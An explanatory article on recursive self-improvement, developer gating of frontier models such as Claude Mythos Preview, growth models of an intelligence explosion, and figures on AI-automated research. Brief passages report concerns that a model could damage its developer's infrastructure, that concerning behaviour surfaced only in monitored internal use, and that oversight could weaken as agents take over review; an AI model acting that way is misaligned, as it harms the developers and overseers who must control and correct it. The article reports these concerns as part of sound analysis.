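# Recursive self-improvement and the gating of AI capability by developers

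## Background: how an AI model is built, used inside the company and released

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. No company has reached the full form of this process, which runs without human direction. But frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability) already use their models to write much of the code and run many of the experiments behind the next models. This is usually called AI research automation.

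Gating means that a developer deliberately restricts who may use a system, at what level of capability, for what purpose and when. It matters to recursive self-improvement because a company with a system that speeds up its own research has a reason to keep that system to itself, since anyone who buys access may get the speed-up too. Whether companies do this depends partly on how models are built and where they are physically stored.

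### The idea of an intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, gave the classic statement of the idea of recursive self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that would greatly outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many retellings drop this proviso, but Nick Bostrom quotes it in a passage that Bookmate reproduces.

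Good's short argument relies mostly on the word "unquestionably". His definition guarantees that the machine is better at design than its human makers, but not how much better the next machine will be, how long it will take to build or what it will cost. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress could slow down even if each machine is better than the one before. Later writers have expressed the condition for acceleration mathematically.

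Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a "seed AI" as a mechanism for the idea. This is a program that improves itself by rewriting its own source code, including the parts that do the rewriting. Proponents contrasted this with human progress, in which knowledge builds on earlier knowledge but the brain that makes the discoveries has hardly changed in ten thousand years. A seed AI would change its equivalent of the brain. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces today's talk of an intelligence explosion back to this idea. In a more cautious strand of work, Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed the kinds of self-improving software and analysed the limits on computation that would hold them back.

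Today's frontier models are neural networks, which early accounts of seed AI listed among the systems that would have more difficulty improving themselves because they weren't designed to do so.

### One model, from training to release

A neural network is an arrangement of arithmetic operations with a vast number of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training run sets. In the first phase, pretraining, the network predicts the next fragment of a text, and a program compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. Many thousands of chips repeat this over an enormous body of text. In the second phase, post-training, the developer turns the network into a usable assistant. One important method, Salvaggio explains, rewards the model for answers that software can check automatically, which suits mathematics and code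 especially well.

Training produces a file of numbers. Anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run the model. But nobody can read the file as a programmer reads source code, find the part responsible for reasoning and write a better one. Making a substantially better model usually takes more training, which requires data, chips and a tested training method.

Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American developer Anthropic, is a useful example because the company documented most of the stages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists its training material: public text from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by earlier models. In post-training, Anthropic aimed to give the model the values set out in a document it calls Claude's constitution. Staff saved "snapshots", copies of the model at different points in training, and kept a "helpful-only"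 version without safeguards so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. For the automated tests of chemical and biological risk, they reported the best score that any snapshot reached.

Early signs in training suggested that the model had very strong general abilities, and Anthropic worried that it could damage the company's infrastructure. So, for the first time, the company held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use an early version widely. The review checked whether the model behaved as its developers intended. The model passed, and internal deployment (use of a system inside the company that made it) began on February 24, 2026.

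Testing continued after that date, and the later testing mattered more. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's admission that the most concerning behaviour emerged only in monitored internal use, after the review. A one-day review leaves little time to simulate long tasks on networked systems. Outside groups, including government organisations, also tested the model for cyber risks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and help with weapons of mass destruction.

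On April 7, six weeks after its staff began using Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. The main reason was that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Roughly 50 partner organisations got access through a programme named Project Glasswing, whose terms limited them to defensive security work. Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

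Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public. In June 2026 it released a successor in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and came with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. The classifiers passed these requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, in fewer than 5% of sessions. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted, and only Glasswing partners could use it. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. People without special access therefore waited more than three months for a model of the same class as the one staff had been using since February, and they still could not use most of its biology and cybersecurity abilities.

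According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic suspended access to both configurations on June 12 after a US government export-control directive. It later restored access. Anthropic still offers separate public and restricted versions. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted security and life-science organisations can use the restricted version, while everyone else can use Fable 5.2, which is again the same model with safeguards.

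### Where the computing power goes

Developers use computing power, or "compute", for the training runs that produce released models, the experiments that precede those runs, and inference, which means running finished models for users. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, distinguishes the final training run from "derisking runs", in which a company tests its ideas at a smaller scale.

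*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it paid for the final training runs of released models. At two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. These figures are rough. They measure spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs may account for a larger share of the actual computation. The MiniMax estimate depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million.

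Most of the research budget goes to the search for a recipe, which involves writing code, running an experiment, reading the result and trying again. This matters for self-improvement because a company can hand that work to AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor and a terminal.

Inference competes for the same chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, but calls the figures somewhat speculative because they come from press reports. Anthropic's compute spending has grown a great deal since. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports, citing the company's share prospectus, that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $11.6 billion. In the third quarter it spent nearly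 $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Training and customer use compete for the same limited computing capacity. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports, citing a source familiar with the matter, that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours of customer use. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic included it in ordinary subscriptions only until June 22 and said that any extension depended on capacity. Automating AI research adds to the demand, because agents that run experiments for the company's own researchers need inference just as customers' agents do.

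### Interfaces, open weights and distillation

Partners used Mythos Preview through an interface. The customer's software sends text to a server, where the model runs and returns text. The weights never leave the data centre. This lets the developer decide who has an account, which requests go through, what a request costs and how long the logs are kept. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) shows the simplest form of this control, an allow-list. Only organisations on the list could call the model, and only from a single cloud region. For its later Mythos-class models, Anthropic also requires customers to accept 30 days of data retention so that it can look for misuse spread over many requests.

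Some developers publish the weights instead. People can then download the open-weight model, run it on their own machines, retrain it and remove its safeguards. The developer cannot take it back. Most companies that release open-weight models have much less compute than the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

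An interface protects the weights, but a rival can still use the model's outputs for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The rival sends a large number of prompts to the stronger model, stores the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This can transfer much of the stronger model's ability without a good part of the experimentation that produced it. Developers also distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

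Distillation of rivals' models happens on a large scale. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. A follower that learns what works from the leaders can run fewer experiments, so final training runs should take up more of its budget. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in company accounts. MiniMax fits it and Z.ai does not, but with only three companies in the sample, they draw no firm conclusion. Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 that diverts suspected distillation requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. A developer that wants stronger protection can keep the model off the market so that rivals cannot query it and collect its answers.

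### Why a developer can restrict a system at all

In the loop through which AI now improves AI, agents write code and run experiments. Staff choose which directions to pursue, review the work and commit chips to a training run. The resulting model then replaces the one inside the agents. This is very different from a program editing itself, and Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. The best answer is probably the company, meaning its people, data centres, accumulated code and models. The models' share of the work is large and growing; Anthropic has said that Claude wrote 80% of the code the company merged. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) calls "closing the loop" Anthropic's core business plan.

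This process makes gating possible. A new model needs a training run that somebody has to pay for. It ends up as a file on servers the company controls, and releasing it is a separate step that the company can delay, limit or reverse. In the older picture, a seed AI might rewrite itself on whatever machine it was running on, and its makers might never get the chance to decide who gets the next version. The June suspension is fairly direct evidence that access to a model can be cut off after release, and also evidence that a government can intervene to do so.

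Distillation is one gap in this control, and theft of the weights would be another. Developers also depend on other firms for hardware. Forlini reports that Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which invest in it, buy its models and compete with it. Being able to shut customers out is also different from being able to supervise what a model does inside the company. That supervision could weaken as agents take over more of the reviewing and deciding, even if the company keeps full control of its chips and interface.

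Three questions need separate answers. The first is whether the system accelerates its own development, which requires comparing the pace of research with and without it. The second is whether the developer restricts the system, which access terms and release dates largely show. The third is whether the restriction is a sign that an intelligence explosion is under way or helps to bring one about.

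Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and gave cyber risk as the main reason. It judged that the model fell short of its threshold for automated research, which is compressing two years of progress into one. The model's gains exceeded the earlier trend, but the company attributed them to factors other than AI-accelerated research, a conclusion it held "with less confidence than for any prior model". By this account, anyone who took the restriction as a sign of runaway self-improvement in April 2026 would have been mistaken.

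## When self-improvement would become an intelligence explosion

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is two years of progress compressed into one. A company could reach that speed and then stay at it or slow down. An intelligence explosion, as most people use the term, requires the speed to keep rising. Whether that happens depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to the research behind the next one. Economists already had a model for this kind of question, and researchers have been adapting it to AI since at least 2017.

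### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The weakest claim about self-improvement is that AI helps the people who build AI. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that found algorithmic changes that cut language models' training time by 1%. This is AI research automation on a small scale, and a 1% saving does very little to speed up the next one.

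Self-sustaining acceleration is a much stronger claim. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for AI progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. This condition matters because developers have been adding staff and chips very quickly, and acceleration caused only by those additions would not be self-sustaining.

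Full recursive self-improvement means that AI systems build their successors without human direction. This would not guarantee that progress accelerates, since improvements may become harder to find. Progress could become self-reinforcing even while people still chose the research directions, if better models raised researchers' output enough. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish being able to automate research from actually automating it, since a company may keep employing researchers after AI can match them at the same cost.

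*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which probably cannot happen in practice. Under the first definition, self-sustaining acceleration can still fall short of an explosion, either because it is so gradual that a tenfold speed-up takes decades or because it reaches a limit after a few months.

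Chan and colleagues focus on an explosion driven by software alone, meaning better algorithms, data, code and research methods with a fixed stock of chips. A company can use an improved model for further research almost immediately, but new chips need factories that take years to build.

### The growth model

The model has two quantities. A is the quality of AI software, and E is the effective amount of research labour, human or automated. Chan and colleagues relate them as follows:

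dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the rate at which software improves. The exponent λ sets how much that rate rises when researchers are added. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate. If λ is lower, doubling them less than doubles the rate, because they duplicate work or get in one another's way. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is zero, a fixed staff improves software by the same percentage every year. If β is above zero, that percentage shrinks as the software gets better.

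Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

(1/A) × dA/dt = A^(−β) × E^λ

So long as people do the research, E grows only when companies hire. Full automation changes this. If better software lets the same chips run twice as many copies of an AI researcher, then doubling A doubles E. Writing E = kA, where k is a constant, turns the growth rate into:

(1/A) × dA/dt = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

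If λ is larger than β, the exponent on the right is positive and growth speeds up as software improves. If λ is smaller, growth slows down. Chan and colleagues define the returns to research effort, r, as λ/β, so growth speeds up when r is above 1.

The step from A to E is exact only when A measures how efficiently a finished model runs. But much of the progress people care about consists of smarter models. For that progress, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to gains in training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that a mathematical model defining A as efficiency describes a "labour explosion", in which AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. He thinks it gives something like a lower bound, because AI would presumably also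 work on making itself more intelligent.

In their worked example, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three subfields of AI in Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). The exponents differ by 0.39, so every doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace for training efficiency. The second then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks. Progress becomes ten times faster after eight and a half doublings. The first nine doublings take about 17 months in total, and by then a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

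Now take λ = 0.8 and β = 1, so r = 0.8. This is still full recursive self-improvement, since AI does all the research and every model builds a better one. But there is no self-sustaining acceleration, because each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before. The same nine doublings take more than six years.

The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how fast. The table applies the same formula to five pairs of values. In each case, the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

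| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | 23 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 91% | 44 months |
| 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 99% | over 24 years |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 115% | never |

The fourth row shows self-sustaining acceleration that is not an intelligence explosion. It is also physically unachievable, because software would have to improve by a factor of about 10^50 before progress was ten times faster. The first row requires an improvement of about 360 times, which is large but has a precedent. Cunningham and colleagues note that the compute needed to match the pretraining performance of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 over the next seven years.

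All five rows leave out the immediate effect of automation. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, a single frontier developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while these companies now employ thousands. If effective labour rises by only a factor of ten at that point, with λ = 0.8 and β = 1, the pace of progress jumps about sixfold and the first doubling takes three weeks. The first five doublings take less than five months in total, compared with almost two years at the old pace. Diminishing returns then slow progress, and after roughly two years it is back to its earlier speed. Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software-driven explosion, but a temporary burst like this would be hard to tell from one while it lasted. Ho and Whitfill make the related point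 that r mainly determines what happens in the long run.

### What the estimates of r are worth

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models. They compared the growth of software quality in each field with the growth of research effort, measured by the number of published papers. An r of 1 means that quality doubles when effort doubles, and an r of 2 means that it quadruples. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9.

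The 90% intervals around those estimates are very wide. For language models the interval runs from about 1.07 to 3.21, so acceleration looks likely if one trusts the method. For the other two fields the intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, which range from a clear slowdown to a faster acceleration than in the worked example.

In a second estimate for language models, Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025 instead of paper counts. Software efficiency grew at a continuous rate of about 1.1 a year, which is equivalent to tripling annually, while compute grew at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. With compute weighted at two-thirds of research spending, research inputs grew at about 1.15, which puts r at roughly 0.96. Changing the measure of effort moved the estimate for language models from the highest of the three to just below the threshold.

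A count of language papers leaves out work from other fields that language models use, such as residual connections, a design from computer vision that makes deep networks easier to train. OpenAI's accounts leave out the academic research it used. Academic labour and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the growth of inputs and raise r. On the output side, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each field, so they had to assume steady progress.

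Some critics give too little weight to a bias in the other direction, which arises because all of these figures come from years when compute was growing enormously. Some software improvements help much only at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gives large gains over older designs when there is a lot of training compute and small gains when there is little. An estimate that credits such gains to research effort alone will be too high for a world in which the stock of chips is fixed. However, Chan and colleagues point out that most estimates ignore improvements made after pretraining, and that a much smarter AI might achieve things that any number of mediocre ones could not.

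The value of 1.40 for λ is particularly doubtful. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, but economists usually assume that λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic and hope that the ratio is more reliable than its parts. Even if it is, the 17-month figure depends on the parts. With the same r, it becomes 23 months if λ is 1 and nearly four years if λ is 0.5.

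### The condition before full automation

AI does not yet do all the research, so E does not grow in proportion to A. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that also applies to partial automation. They multiply three elasticities, each of which gives the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to software efficiency) > 1

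The first factor is r. After full automation, research effort rises one for one with software quality, so the product of the other two factors is 1 and the condition reduces to the one above.

They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They set the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year, and the third factor at 6.5. With these values, progress would keep accelerating on its own if one extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. One point is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. They roughly estimate that the actual gain has been 9% per point since coding agents launched in early 2025. They based this on a survey in which Anthropic staff reported a fourfold speed-up, but they think that figure is very likely too high.

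This is probably the best single test available, but the gap between 9% and 15% is less certain than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of annual software progress ranging from 1.5-fold, for small-scale pretraining, to tenfold, for the whole process of building a model. At tenfold, with everything else unchanged, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to around 7%, which 9% exceeds. Estimates below threefold would instead raise the threshold. Technical workers surveyed by the research organisation METR also reported speed-ups of only 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold speed-up over the same period comes to about 4% a point, below even the 7% threshold. Research inputs have also started to grow faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth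 in inputs lowers the estimated return unless software progress speeds up too.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress has not passed the threshold, but that research is becoming more responsive to AI capability. They add that progress could pass the threshold and later fall back below it. Suppose a training process has two necessary stages that use equal compute. If AI eliminates nearly all the compute needed for one stage, the total falls by about half, and further work on that stage saves almost nothing. Some software also has little room for improvement. A routine that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. In either case, AI could produce a "growth spurt" that ends when researchers reach the parts AI cannot improve. This possibility matters when interpreting early evidence, because agents are likely to do best at tasks with quick, checkable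 results.

### Computing power for experiments

Diminishing returns are the only friction that r already includes. The simple model leaves out the others. Of those, compute for experiments has the most data, though still not much.

A large automated workforce might get more out of the same chips by choosing its experiments carefully and learning from small ones, or it might spend most of its time waiting for compute. Economists measure how easily labour can replace compute with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute, but if it is below 1, compute caps research effort however many researchers there are.

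Whitfill and Wu worked out how this changes the condition for an explosion. If σ is above 1, r above 1 is still enough. If σ is below 1, endless acceleration requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves, and in that case a fixed human staff could have set off an explosion without help from AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

They then estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 yearly observations. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over those years. If companies respond by buying far more compute per employee, compute and labour are substitutes, and the estimate based on raw compute was 2.58. But the largest models were also growing, so a near-frontier experiment cost more each year. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate was −0.10,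 which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the lowest value the model allows. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

The first version of the model permits a software-driven explosion, while the second nearly rules it out. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant in the data, but the second version's estimate depends on changes in that number. They acknowledge that the estimate could therefore be badly wrong.

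The answer depends on whether small experiments predict what works at large scale. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs, but the transformer's advantage barely shows at small scale. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that algorithmic progress has reduced the compute that experiments need and could continue to do so. Whitfill and Wu reply that the same progress makes the largest training runs more powerful by the same proportion, so an experiment near the frontier still takes the same share of the company's chips.

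Even if compute and labour are complements, software progress could still speed up greatly, depending on how strongly they complement each other. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a standard formula with a σ of about 0.83. At that value, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of about 30. A year of progress would take about twelve days, which is an intelligence explosion by the definition of Chan and colleagues, although progress would not accelerate endlessly. If σ were near zero, there would be hardly any speed-up.

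Ho and Whitfill consider the case in between, where σ is exactly 1. Extra labour always helps, but its effect is proportional to labour's share of research spending. They put compute at about two-thirds of that spending, so when only labour grows, r falls to about a third of its estimated value. All of their central estimates are then below 1. Anyone who cites 1.2 to 1.9 as evidence for an explosion therefore also assumes that extra labour can largely replace extra compute.

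### Data and tasks that resist automation

Models have learned mostly from internet text, and Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. Human demonstrations also become less useful as AI overtakes the people giving them. In mathematics and coding, developers have got around these limits by training models on the models' own attempts, which are checked automatically. This approach suits AI research well, since an agent can change a training method, run it and measure the result, but it suits biology much less because experiments there are slow and noisy.

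It is unclear how much of past software progress came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most of it did. If so, better filtering of pretraining text would be a gain developers can make only once. The exercises and simulated environments used in post-training are more promising, because AI can help build them.

Because data is uneven, Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce economic value. The research loop can accelerate even if only the narrow capabilities improve. A company's training efficiency could therefore explode, with extraordinary results in software and mathematics, while its models made ordinary progress at messier work. They think this is more likely in the near term than acceleration in all capabilities. Narrow progress might still improve broad capabilities, for example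 if the AI discovered a way to learn from far fewer examples.

Tasks that AI cannot do limit how much it can speed up research. If AI instantly completes the work that used to take 90% of a project's time, and the remaining 10% takes as long as before, the project gets only ten times faster. According to Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the overall gain depends on the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. A model can therefore improve enormously at tasks it already does well with little effect on the pace of research.

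Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. This result holds in their model, and it shifts the disagreement to how fast the list of human tasks will shrink. Chan and colleagues say data are lacking on which tasks will resist automation. *An apple-picking model of AI R&D*, by Cunningham and Shetty, describes agents that quickly use up the improvements within their reach. A commentary on it, *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, suggests that experiments are unlikely to settle the question soon. Today's agents probably cannot complete the whole research loop, so tests will show diminishing returns even if a later model that could complete it would behave quite differently.

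### Work that has to happen in sequence

The standard model has no limit on how much research can happen at once. It implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes, which is absurd, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time. The economist Philip Trammell's *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (2026) corrects this with a model, described by Ho and Whitfill, in which the current level of software limits how much a sudden increase in research effort can achieve. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that this changes the test for whether the loop would explode. In the conventional model, one can check whether software quality has grown faster than research inputs. Bounded parallelisation adds another parameter, so historical growth rates no longer suffice.

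Training runs are the most obvious sequential step, and they can take three months or more. Ord bases his analysis on this kind of delay, which he calls the generation time, meaning the time from one AI to the improved AI it helps to build. The standard equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain went back into research immediately. Ord models improvement in separate steps instead and asks when capability could reach infinity in finite time.

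Ord's theorem gives two conditions for a singularity. The gains from successive steps must add up without limit, and the steps must get shorter fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period. If the first step takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, all of them fit into four years. If no step can take less than, say, a week, there is no singularity, however large the gains. Growth can still be faster than exponential, and Ord regards this as the default for explosive growth once delays are taken into account.

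Taken literally, the doublings in Chan and colleagues' worked example get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into less than 19 months. The third doubling takes less time than a three-month training run. Beyond that point, the example works only if one run delivers several doublings or if the gains come from improving an existing model. Chan and colleagues mention post-training and more efficient training as ways around the training delay, but say it is unclear how much they can help.

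An intelligence explosion in the looser sense could happen even with a fixed delay. If every three-month cycle made software ten times better, one year would bring as much progress as about five years at the current pace. Ord suggests that an explosion might go through several phases. Growth would accelerate while automation shortened the cycle from human to machine speed. Once the cycle could get no shorter, growth would continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, then level off as the technology approached a limit. That limit could be the best possible neural network on existing chips, or a lack of training data, and the technology could reach it well before any limit on intelligence itself.

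Ord also warns against reading too much into a rising growth rate. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would be alarming, but it does not imply a singularity, and no finite amount of data can show that one is coming. Whether AI progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale, so any claim that it is accelerating needs to specify one. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard chess rating, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

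### Chips and revenue

The frictions so far apply to a fixed stock of chips, but better AI also brings in money and helps engineers design hardware. Davidson and colleagues add both effects to the model, in which advances in one field of research help the others and higher output pays for more research. They run a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, with software research fully automated and research in other sectors only 5% automated. It reaches a mathematical singularity within six years.

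Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough, subjective odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The ordering is plausible, since more chips relieve the shortage that might stop a software-driven explosion. The hardware loops are also slower and more exposed to politics. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

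The economic loop can operate within a single company, which sells access to better models and uses the revenue to buy more chips for the next ones. Cunningham and colleagues say this is self-evidently happening already. The loop depends on customers, so a developer that keeps its strongest model for its own researchers gives up some of the revenue that would pay for their experiments.

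## How much AI now speeds up its own development

The growth model depends on how fast AI capability improves and how much each improvement adds to research, both of which are hard to observe. Companies can much more easily count lines of code, agent hours and finished tasks, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all reported such figures between June and November 2026. METR also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to estimate the pace of progress itself.

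### Code and experiments at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that 80% of the lines merged into the company's codebase in May 2026 could be traced to Claude, up from the low single digits before the coding agent Claude Code launched in February 2025. The true share may be higher, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. Anthropic published the figure in June 2026, days after it filed to go public, as Tom's Hardware points out.

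The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat for the four years before 2025. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, partly because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Some of the new code is work that nobody would have done by hand. In April, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to the job for that long, so the fixes were worth much less to it than four years of an engineer's time.

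The extra code probably still helps research. Kwa (2026) argues that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, though others at METR, where Kwa works, disagree. The argument assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. The gain also depends on how much code matters to research. As a rough calculation, if research output depends equally on code and on everything else, eight times the code with the rest unchanged gives about 2.8 times the output (the square root of eight). If code has a weight of only a fifth, the result is about 1.5 times the output. Both figures are lower if a line of code is worth less now than it was before 2025.

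Anthropic also tests whether its models can do experimental work. With every release, it gives the new model the training code for a small AI model. The task is to speed this code up as much as possible without making its results wrong. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to reach fourfold. This is good evidence that models now beat people at optimising code towards a fixed target. As Anthropic acknowledges, it is only weak evidence about real training runs, because the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Engineers have presumably removed most of the easy inefficiencies from the code used to train frontier models.

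In a second experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The scale ran from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers scored about 23% after roughly a week. The agents scored 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute. They proposed the hypotheses, designed the tests and shared findings with one another.

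People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so some of the 97% may reflect methods that suited only the small test setting. The two percentages also do not compare speed, because the agents had around ten times as many working hours as two people have in a week. The extra hours matter less in practice because a company can run many agents in parallel.

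Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic picked out 129 moments in real sessions when one of its researchers took a detour while working with Claude on an open-ended problem. It showed various models the work up to each of these moments and asked them for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. It preferred Opus 4.5's step 51% of the time in November 2025 and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026.

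A score above half is not surprising, because Anthropic had selected moments when the researcher went wrong. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, the models' suggestions beat that move only about 20% of the time. If a fifth of research decisions were like the first set and the rest like the second, the model would do better than the researcher about 29% of the time. That could help someone who can recognise a good suggestion, but it falls far short of directing an investigation. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either score alone, because the test stayed the same.

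According to a later Anthropic index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index weights tasks by the time people would spend on them and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

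### What it means to be four times as productive

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

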